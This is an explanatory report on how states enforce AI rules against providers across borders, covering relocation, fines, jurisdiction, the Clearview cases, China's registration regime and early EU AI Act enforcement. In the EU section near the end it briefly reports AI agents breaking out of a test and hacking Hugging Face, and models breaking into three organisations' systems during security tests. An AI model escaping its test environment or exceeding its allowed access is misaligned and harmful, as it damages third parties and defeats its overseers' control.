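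Chip supply also limits where a provider can go. A country with cheap power and no AI law is of little use to a provider that cannot get a licence to send advanced chips there. Customers can limit the choice too, as when a hospital insists that patient data stay in Europe. Some companies want strict law at home to help them sell abroad. Computer Weekly reports that Abelia, a Norwegian technology association, wants Norway's AI law to match the EU's as closely as possible so that its members can sell into the EU without obstruction.

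Legal risk includes the obsolescing bargain, in which a host demands more from a company once it has built there. The company's threat to leave is credible only if complying would cost more than replacing what it would leave behind. If a new rule cost an operator $10 million a year, complying for ten years would cost $100 million. Replacing its building and grid connection elsewhere would cost $600 million, so its threat would not be credible. A tenant in the same building that faced the same yearly cost but could move its work abroad for $5 million would recover the cost of moving within a year, so its threat would be credible.

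### What can leave, and how quickly

| What moves | How | Main obstacles | Is a threat to move it credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | A new parent company abroad takes over the old one | Legal fees, tax | Yes, but hardware and users stay where they were |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Copying over a network | Finding spare chips at the other end | Yes, if the service is small or the provider has capacity elsewhere |
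| Chips | Dismantling and shipping | Export licences, customs, finding a building with power | Sometimes, over months |
| Buildings and grid connections | They cannot move | | No, though a threat not to build the next one may be |

Startups call moving a company's registration to another country a "flip", and they often do it without moving many people. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on 71 interviews with founders and executives, mostly of companies that had moved from the EU to the United States or Britain. All the companies that moved did so only in part. Typically, the holding company and a sales team were in the United States while the engineers stayed in Europe, and in some cases the American entity was little more than a shell.

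A provider can move a model's weights to another country faster than it can move its staff. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Setting up and testing the service in the new country takes longer, and a large service also needs thousands of available chips there.

### Do safety rules drive AI companies abroad?

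Technology companies often warn governments that strict rules will send AI development to laxer countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several examples. OpenAI told the British government in April 2025 that investment and talent would go where regulation encourages AI development. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 per cent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Anthropic warned the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of a shortage of energy rather than strict rules.

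The source for one of Abiri's examples doesn't support it. He writes that OpenAI warned in a submission to the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with little oversight. On the page he cites, OpenAI (2025) complains that Chinese companies benefit from American state laws because those laws are easier to enforce against domestic firms, which is not an argument about companies relocating.

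Providers sometimes threaten to leave a market rather than a host state. DW quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act and would "cease operating" if it couldn't. OpenAI could have carried out this threat without moving any servers.

Abiri argues mainly against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Three of his points bear on relocation. First, good rules can attract investment, as when firms in a supervised trial scheme run by Britain's financial regulator raised 15 per cent more funding. Second, citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he attributes Europe's lag in technology to causes other than regulation of the industry, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy. Third, China,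 which is supposed to benefit from Western caution, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Regulators there held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months during a security assessment.

The point about China is persuasive, since a company can only move to a lax country if one exists. The evidence on investment is weaker, because the trial scheme was for financial products and the survey was about digital assets. Abiri presents that survey, in which 57 per cent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth, as early data on AI regulation. He also accepts that badly designed rules can do harm.

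Actual moves are a better guide than threats to move, and they are uncommon. Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence on startup relocation*, estimate that 3.3 to 4.3 per cent of European startups with venture capital relocate, and that 97 per cent of those keep some operations at home. Firms with few physical assets move more often than manufacturers, which is consistent with the table above. For the founders who spoke to the European Investment Bank, the most important immediate trigger was that American investors wanted companies incorporated in the United States. The founders also complained about the AI Act, data protection, labour law, monthly tax filings and notaries.

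Surveys and press reports add little. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that 24 per cent of founders have moved their headquarters because of regulation or are considering it, but this figure doesn't separate those who have moved from those who are only considering it. IO+'s *European tech exodus* names two firms, Remote and Bird, that blamed heavy regulation in Europe. However, Remote helps companies hire staff abroad, and its founders originally set it up in San Francisco.

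None of these works documents an AI company moving its hardware or development to escape a safety rule. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because most AI safety law is very new and the studies cover European startups, so they would miss a move by a large American or Chinese developer.

Copyright is the clearest sign that law can affect where AI work happens. The UK government said in a consultation that Britain's unclear copyright rules lead leading developers to train their models in countries where the rules are clearer or more permissive. *Permission to learn*, by the British think tank Onward, adds that even London-based Stability AI says it trains entirely abroad. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government is more cautious. It still expects flexible copyright law to attract training, but says that other factors matter and that the evidence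 is limited.

Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so a developer can avoid Britain's by training a model in another country and then offering it to British users. Developers could avoid a safety rule in the same way if it covered only hardware on national territory. The EU's AI Act instead covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company or its servers are, so a provider can't avoid it by moving its servers.

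A provider can respond to a rule of this kind by keeping its product out of the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11 per cent were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. The companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market in the first five months of 2026.

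Smaller companies may change the product instead. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports a survey in which a third of developers at small European technology firms had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60 per cent had not. Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that companies could also choose the EU member state whose official testing scheme interprets the Act most conveniently for them. She describes this as a risk, not as something that has already happened.

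### When a fine is enough

A provider that stays in a market may still break its rules if the breach pays. Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have used a simple condition for this. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F ≥ G

F is the size of the fine, G is what the company gains from the breach, and p is the chance that officials both detect and punish the breach. G might be the money saved by skipping safety tests, or the profit from launching a few months early.

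For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the AI Act sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a breach is worth €12 million:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 80% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 80% |
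| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million | 40% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 4% |

The largest company looks easy to deter only because every row uses the same gain. Larger companies usually gain more from a breach. If the gain were always 1.2 per cent of turnover, deterring any company with turnover above €500 million would take the same 40 per cent chance of a fine.

Regulators also rarely start with the maximum fine. If the company with €1 billion in turnover expected a fine of €10 million, it would still gain €2 million overall, even if it were certain to pay. The regulator could remove that profit by also making the company hand over its gain. A small company may also be hard to deter, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If it has €5 million in assets, a fine of €15 million deters it no more than one of €5 million.

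For other breaches, the Act as adopted in 2024 caps fines at 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, 3 per cent or €15 million for most other duties, and 1 per cent or €7.5 million for giving authorities misleading information. For these three caps, the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies and the higher amount to all others. A startup with €20 million in turnover that ignored the rules for high-risk systems would therefore risk at most €600,000. Fines for general-purpose models have been available only since August 2026, so companies can hardly estimate p from experience.

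### Losses larger than a fine

A company may fear the loss of a market, a lender or a chip supplier more than any fine. If r is the chance of such a loss and L its size, the condition becomes

p × F + r × L ≥ G

Suppose the company with €1 billion in turnover earns €60 million a year in profit from the EU. A 10 per cent chance of losing that market for one year costs it €6 million on average. The expected fine then needs to be only €6 million instead of €12 million, so the chance of a €30 million fine needed to make the company comply falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The AI Act provides a basis for this threat by allowing the European Commission to make a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

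The law caps fines, but a provider excluded from a market keeps losing business there until the exclusion ends. Private companies can also act much faster than regulators, because a lender or supplier can withdraw on suspicion alone, as some did in Southeast Asia in November 2026. A provider can keep trading while it contests a fine in court for years, but it cannot run a service if the chips it needs are never delivered. The home state can apply equally direct pressure. GovAI notes that American export controls led Anthropic to pull two of its models, Fable and Mythos.

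This pressure is strong only for the breaches that lenders and suppliers care about. They have reacted to suspicions about Chinese customers because American law puts their business at risk. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice creates no such risk for Nvidia, so r may be close to zero in that case. Excluding a popular service from a market also hurts its users, which makes governments reluctant to do it.

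### Landlord, cloud company and developer

The developer, the cloud company and the landlord all earn money from the same service, but a breach affects them differently. The developer gets most of the gain, because it saves the cost of the tests or sells the forbidden product. If it rents its computing, it also has the least to abandon by moving. It worries most about the market state, where its paying users are.

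A cloud company earns the same fee whether or not the developer obeys the law. But it owns expensive chips and will need more, so angering a supplier state is a serious risk. A company with thousands of customers loses little revenue by dropping a suspicious one. It has more to lose if that customer provides a large part of its revenue or belongs to the same corporate group.

A colocation landlord rents out space, power and cooling, and may have good reasons not to know what a tenant's machines do. Honest customers pay for privacy and may avoid a landlord who asks too many questions. A less respectable reason can be to keep collecting rent from a tenant who may be in breach of the law. If the law punishes only those who knowingly help with a breach, a landlord who investigates and finds one must either evict the tenant or risk a penalty.

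Suppose a tenant pays $20 million a year and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is breaking the law. A check costs $100,000, and an eviction would leave the space empty for a year. Checking then costs the landlord $1.1 million on average, while not checking costs nothing. A legislature could make landlords liable whether or not they knew. But with a penalty of $100 million and a 10 per cent chance that officials catch a guilty tenant, not checking would cost $500,000 on average, which is still less than the cost of checking.

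If the landlord could find a new tenant within three months, however, it would check, because the average cost of checking would fall to $350,000. Legislatures can also require the check and fine landlords who skip it, so officials no longer have to prove what a landlord knew. American export rules partly ease that burden by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge. A duty to check might cost landlords fairly little where demand for space exceeds supply, as operators in Malaysia said it did in November 2026.

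## How far a state's legal authority reaches

A duty to check tenants has little effect on a landlord the government cannot punish. If France imposed such a duty on every data centre with French users, the Malaysian landlord in the medical chatbot example would break French law by ignoring it. But French officials could not go to Malaysia to collect a fine.

Lawyers therefore distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for a person or an activity. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its courts' authority to hear a case against someone. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience through official acts, such as seizing servers or arresting a manager, and it normally stops at the border. In this example, France has jurisdiction to prescribe and perhaps to adjudicate, but not to enforce.

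### When a state may make rules for people abroad

A state needs an accepted connection with whatever it regulates. Four grounds matter most for AI services:

| Ground | Connection with the state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct or property is in the state | Malaysia regulates the chatbot's servers |
| Nationality | The person or company belongs to the state | India regulates the developer, and Singapore the cloud company |
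| Effects | Conduct elsewhere has substantial effects in the state | France regulates the advice that French patients receive |
| Protection | Conduct elsewhere threatens the state's security or basic functions | Any state acts against a service that helps people forge its passports |

The grounds overlap, and lawyers divide them in different ways. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* follows an influential American summary of the law, the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, and counts substantial effects as part of the territorial ground. American chip controls, which still apply to a product after it is sold abroad, fit none of the four grounds neatly. Several states can also have a good claim at once, so Malaysia, India and France could all lawfully give the chatbot's developer contradictory orders.

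A state's right to apply its laws to events abroad does not include a right to enforce them there, as the *Lotus* case shows. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that the trial broke no rule of international law, since the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship. But it also said that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could arrest the officer because he had come to Turkey. If the *Lotus* had turned back to Marseille, Turkish law would still have covered him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there without France's permission.

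To punish a foreign company, a government must find a target within its own borders, such as a bank account, a subsidiary or a visiting executive. Otherwise it needs help from the state where the company is. Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, but they are much less willing to collect another government's fines. According to the *Restatement*, American courts refuse to do so unless a statute or an international agreement provides for it.

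A company's home state can more easily obtain data held abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from a company under American jurisdiction even if the data is stored in another country. The company's staff can copy the data from an office in the United States, so nobody has to enter the foreign data centre, and an American court can punish the company if it refuses. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach.

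### Local buildings, foreign operators

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates how many data centres are open to this kind of order, using a list of projects outside the United States. In 2024 the researchers put a standard question about each of 193 countries to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They reviewed every entry themselves, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports. By the third quarter of 2024 the list had 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. It includes supercomputers and clouds as well as ordinary data centres, and some of the projects were only planned. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

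| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 1% or less | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for almost half of the investment, so they evidently included many of the most expensive sites. The study concludes that foreign companies operated projects worth about 53 per cent of the investment, but it seems to count Chinese companies as foreign even inside China. Their projects outside China made up only 1 per cent of the value, so the foreign share is probably closer to 49 per cent and the domestic share closer to 15.

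The study then adds the computing on American soil. It uses an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that the United States has 54 per cent of the world's capacity. If American companies run 48 per cent of the rest, the United States has some legal claim over

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

or about 76 per cent of the world's computing. With the share for AI projects, 56 per cent, the result is 80 per cent.

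These totals are rough, because few projects have published chip counts. The study uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, assuming that twice the money buys twice the capacity. But a billion dollars buys more where labour is cheap, and the largest cloud companies probably get discounts on chips. Many projects also have no published cost. Another problem is that the Synergy figure describes the huge data centres of the biggest companies, whereas the other 775 projects are of all sizes.

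The missing operator names affect the American share even more. That share would stay at 48 per cent if American companies ran none of the investment without a named operator, rise to 75 per cent if they ran the same proportion of it as they do of the rest, and reach 84 per cent if they ran all of it. The true share could be lower than 48 per cent, because some governments, China's in particular, under-report their computing, and including more Chinese projects would reduce the American share.

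A government that requires local data centres may get less control than it expects. It gains the power to stop a service, whoever the operator is, but it cannot be sure that the service will keep running or that no other state can read the data. An American court could order an American operator in Malaysia to hand over records, and American officials might order it to drop a customer. Malaysia could seize the servers in response, but they may be of little use without the operator's software and engineers.

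The home state's control over a company is also limited, because it depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. According to the study, the United States would probably have to negotiate with host governments before regulating AI through operators abroad.

A host could look for a domestic operator instead, but there are few of them, and about 12 per cent of local projects reported serious setbacks such as delays or cancellation. In Malaysia the figure was 30 per cent. American companies now sell "sovereign" products to governments that worry about depending on foreign operators. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reviewed such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they add some local control but often change the form of the dependence without ending it.

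A host state that only wants to close dangerous services may find this easier when the operator is foreign, because the host can still cut the power and the home state can also put pressure on the operator's headquarters.

### States with no chips to switch off

Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind and one that every state has, but a state can use it only on machines within its territory. They sorted countries by the best Nvidia chips that six big cloud companies offered there in 2023. Seventeen countries, including the United States and China, had chips suited to training advanced models and were labelled the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only an older chip from 2017 that is more useful for running finished models. The rest of the world, the "Compute Desert", had no public cloud GPUs from these companies, so most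 governments had none within their territory to regulate.

A government in the Compute North could require an audit before a company trains a model on local machines, and so influence what reaches the world market. A government in the Compute South could decide which finished models run on its territory, but would have much less influence over how companies make them. A rich country in the Compute Desert can build its own computing capacity or use diplomacy, but a poor one has few such options.

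These groups can change quickly. Malaysia was in the Compute South in 2023, with a single cloud region that offered only the 2017 chip. The same Oxford team published a new count in 2025, which ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes. It covers nine cloud companies, three of them European, and finds AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries, 24 of which can host training. The Decoder gives the number of regions that each group of companies runs:

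| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, Europe) | 27 | 6 |

So at least 61 of the American companies' regions must be outside the United States. The EU contains more regions than the United States, but non-EU companies run at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions. The count leaves out smaller local cloud companies, so it somewhat overstates Europe's dependence on foreign ones.

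### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign providers

The EU's AI Act uses the EU's market to regulate companies elsewhere. It covers companies anywhere that put an AI system or model on the EU market, and organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work. It also covers providers and professional users outside the EU if their system's output is intended for use inside it. Without this last rule, the Act would not cover a company in India that used an AI system to diagnose scans from a French hospital, if the system had never been offered in Europe. The Act's exceptions include military and national security uses and systems that serve only scientific research.

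The Indian developer of the medical chatbot would come under the Act when it offered the service to French patients, but officials would still have no way to make it pay a fine. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU, before putting a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents available for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. Foreign providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical ones, face a similar requirement.

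A representative gives officials someone to question, but it does not have to hold any of the provider's money. A developer could appoint a small law firm in Dublin and keep all its assets in Bangalore. The Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider, so the AI Office could not simply demand payment from the law firm.

Removal from the market is a more serious threat. The Commission can order it for general-purpose models, and national authorities can order it for dangerous AI systems. If the developer ignores the order, officials can still act against app stores, hospitals and other businesses in the EU that supply or use the product. They have much less control over individuals who visit a foreign website. A provider also loses only its European business, so the order is no threat to a company that sells nothing there.

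### The Clearview fines

Clearview AI is close to such a company. It is an American firm that has collected more than 60 billion images from the internet, many of them of Europeans, and it sells face searches mainly to law enforcement. It has never fully launched operations in Europe, according to Biometric Update. Four EU authorities and the British one have fined it under data protection law:

| Country | Date | Fine | Later developments |
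|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in court |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid, and the data is still on Clearview's servers |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in May 2023 for disobeying the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Threat of up to €5.1 million more if the breach continued |

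The EU fines add up to €95.7 million, or slightly over €100 million with the extra Dutch penalty. Clearview seems to have paid none of it, based on *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an April investigation by the Greek news outlet Solomon. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, says that Clearview ignores the EU decisions and has not challenged them in court.

If a company can safely ignore one fine, it can ignore a second. The French authority gave Clearview two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports that the company sent no proof of compliance, so the authority demanded another €5.2 million, or 52 days of penalties.

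Biometric Update reports that Italy's data protection authority turned to the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially. Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, has suggested that an American judge might then order the company to comply, but he has also complained that there is no international convention to rely on. Without one, his plan seems unlikely to succeed, at least in collecting a fine, because of the American rule against collecting foreign fines.

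The AI Act's requirement to appoint an authorised representative would probably not have helped. Data protection law already requires a foreign company in Clearview's position to appoint a representative in the EU, and Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* reports that Clearview never has. The duty works for companies that intend to obey the law, which are the companies regulators least need it for. The AI Act bans AI systems that build face databases by scraping images indiscriminately, but it might not cover Clearview if the company has no customers in the EU and nobody there uses its results.

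Britain is the only country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had no jurisdiction to issue it. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed this ruling in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that working for foreign police forces does not exempt the company from British law. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified.

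Clearview then appealed on jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three points in dispute, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. The court has to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether it falls outside British law because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that the appeal fails if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, because Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

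All three questions concern jurisdiction to prescribe. If the regulator won, the judgment would confirm that British law covers Clearview, but the regulator would still have to collect £7.5 million from a company in New York. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business. This is hard to reconcile with its conduct in Italy, where it has left a similar order unfulfilled for years. Perhaps it fears that a British judgment reached after a full defence on the merits would carry more weight with American judges or customers.

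States can also reach a company without local assets by punishing its local customers or using criminal law. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview. In Austria, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in October 2025, and TRT World (2025) reports that the company's executives could face personal liability and even prison. The United States might well refuse to extradite them, but an executive wanted in Austria could be arrested while changing planes in Vienna, much as the officer of the *Lotus* was arrested in Turkey.

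Courts in Clearview's home country, the United States, have had more success, because the company could not ignore them as it had ignored the Italian regulator. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims against Clearview, many of them under an Illinois law on biometric data. The settlement gives the people in the database a 23 per cent stake in the company. The parties valued that stake at roughly $50 million.

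Clearview is an extreme case, and the largest AI developers are much more exposed to enforcement in Europe. When France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in 2024, partly over its chatbot's use of press articles, Google did not contest the findings and settled, according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. Google has offices, customers and advertising revenue in France. The Clearview fines are a better guide to what would happen with a small provider that runs a harmful service from abroad and does not need European customers.

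### A host that gives up its authority

Even over machines on its own soil, a host can agree not to use its authority. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. The draft had no legal force, and any final law may differ from it. It describes three kinds of data centre that would operate at least partly under foreign law:

| Type | Who would use it | Which law would apply |
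|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for itself | The foreign state's law, with immunities set out in a treaty |
| Extended hub | Customers of an operator that has an agreement with a foreign government | The foreign state's law, under a treaty |
| Virtual hub | Customers of a Saudi service provider | For the customers' content, the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved |

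The private hub resembles an embassy, which local police may not enter without consent. Estonia has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important government records under a treaty signed in 2017. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centres stay under the law of the customers' own countries. Hosts offer these protections because foreign governments and companies may otherwise be afraid to put sensitive data within reach of local officials.

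An AI service with millions of users is more likely to hurt people than a backup of Estonia's land register, and the Saudi plan could leave the service with no effective regulator. Suppose the medical chatbot ran in an extended hub under Indian law. If it harmed patients in France, French officials could not enter the hub, and Saudi officials would have promised not to interfere. India would have the authority to act, but its officials would be far from the machines and its own residents might be unharmed.

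The law in force would no longer provide for Saudi officials to act, so their inaction would not count as under-enforcement. Saudi Arabia would still have the physical means to act, since the hub would presumably depend on the Saudi grid. But cutting the power could breach a treaty with another government and alarm the scheme's other customers. Much would depend on how the treaty dealt with emergencies and how quickly Saudi Arabia could end it.

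### A host that shields its companies

A host state can also obstruct foreign regulators while keeping its own authority, often without a special law. The United States refuses to collect foreign fines, which protects Clearview quite well. Some states go further and pass blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign orders or give evidence to foreign officials. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the chatbot ran in Shanghai, a cloud company there could break Chinese law by telling French investigators who its customer was.

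Blocking statutes often fail to protect companies with large interests abroad. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and in 2018 the EU extended it to the sanctions on Iran that the United States was restoring. Large European companies, including the oil firm Total and the shipping line Maersk, pulled out of Iran anyway. They had more to lose in the American market than from any penalty a European authority was likely to impose. An AI provider that needs foreign customers or foreign chips would probably make the same choice. A provider with no interests abroad hardly needs a statute to protect its money, though one could still help it by keeping evidence from foreign authorities.

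A powerful state can also pressure the regulator's government. Anadolu Agency reports that President Trump has called EU fines on American technology firms "discriminatory" and "unfair". In February 2025 he told officials to consider tariffs in response to such foreign fines. The EU has continued to fine American firms, including the social network X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025. A smaller market state might decide that a fine was not worth risking a tariff, and outsiders could easily mistake its inaction for a lack of legal authority.

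## What a regulator needs in order to enforce

A regulator with undisputed legal authority can still fail to finish a case. Suppose Malaysia outlawed AI services that give dangerous medical advice, and its regulator received a complaint about the medical chatbot. Officials would have to open a file, obtain the chatbot's records, test the model, order a change and defend the order in court, probably while the data centre's owner lobbied their minister. They would need six resources:

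| Resource | What officials use it for | How a case stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Demanding documents, ordering changes, imposing fines | They show that the model is dangerous, and the company ignores them |
| Staff | Reading complaints and following them up | The complaint stays in a queue |
| Technical skill | Testing the model and judging the company's account of it | They accept an explanation they cannot check |
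| Access to information | Learning that a breach exists and who is responsible | Nobody opens a case |
| Money to litigate | Defending an order through several appeals | They settle cheaply or give up |
| Political backing | Acting against a company the government values | The minister leaves the order unsigned |

Litigation alone can take years. The British data protection regulator fined Clearview in May 2022 and was still defending its jurisdiction in October 2026.

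If the steps were independent, a regulator's chance of finishing a case would be the product of its chances at each step. A regulator with a 95 per cent chance at five steps and a 10 per cent chance at the sixth would finish about 8 per cent of its cases (0.95⁵ × 0.1). Making one of the strong steps certain would add less than half a percentage point, while raising the weak one to 50 per cent would let the regulator finish about 39 per cent. In practice the steps are not independent. A minister who backs a regulator can also find it money, and outside experts can make up for missing staff, but hiring more engineers does little for an agency that cannot give orders.

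### How China registers AI services

China is the host, home and market state for most of the AI services its residents use, so its officials can usually reach the company, its managers and its machines. They rarely face the problem that European regulators had with Clearview.

Interim rules in force since August 2023 require providers to assess and register generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. The procedure before launch is roughly as follows:

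1. The provider tests its own service. A technical standard from 2024 tells it to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data and to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, which must answer 90 per cent of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.
2. The provider sends its results and other documents to the local cyberspace office. Officials there review the application and can question the model themselves.
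3. The local office passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which makes the final decision and publishes a list of accepted services.
4. The provider launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

An app that only calls a model already on the national list has a shorter route, because the local office can register it alone. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for June:

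| Date in 2026 | Services on the national list | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

The national list grew by 26 per cent in four months and local registrations by 60 per cent, so local offices are registering a growing share of services. Shanghai had 211 registered services by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

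China evidently has enough staff to process large numbers of applications, but it is harder to tell how many services run without registration. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* reports that China had 10,740 companies in large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields in June 2026. The gap between that figure and the number of registered services does not measure evasion, because many of these companies have no public chatbot to register and one company can register several services.

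Local officials act against some unregistered services. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned a company for offering the public access to ChatGPT without a security assessment, and ordered it to stop. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unregistered services, among other things, and the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase. That total includes products with other faults, such as tools that undress people in photographs. The administration's latest notice doesn't give the number of penalties or refused applications.

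Large companies sometimes comply before officials have to act. New rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the date approached. The rules seem to have deterred them, although the companies may have decided that these agents were not worth seeking approval for. Providers can still offer such services if they go through the procedure, and one humanlike service was among the 133 that joined the national list in September and October.

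The same notice records only one change to an existing entry in those two months. Developers update their models often, so either the rules allow most updates without a new filing or officials pay much less attention to a service after its launch. Registration also serves political censorship, since providers must respect "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content the authorities forbid. Being listed is therefore not good evidence that a service is safe.

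### The EU's first four months

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

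*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when these powers began. The office as a whole is larger, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports it. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

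The European Commission learned of its first large AI case from the companies involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Their cooperation was useful, but the Commission might have known nothing if they had kept quiet.

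The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

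The missing summaries were easy to detect because an official can check from Brussels whether a company has published a document. Safety claims are much harder to check. The Commission is therefore building its own secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying on what their developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

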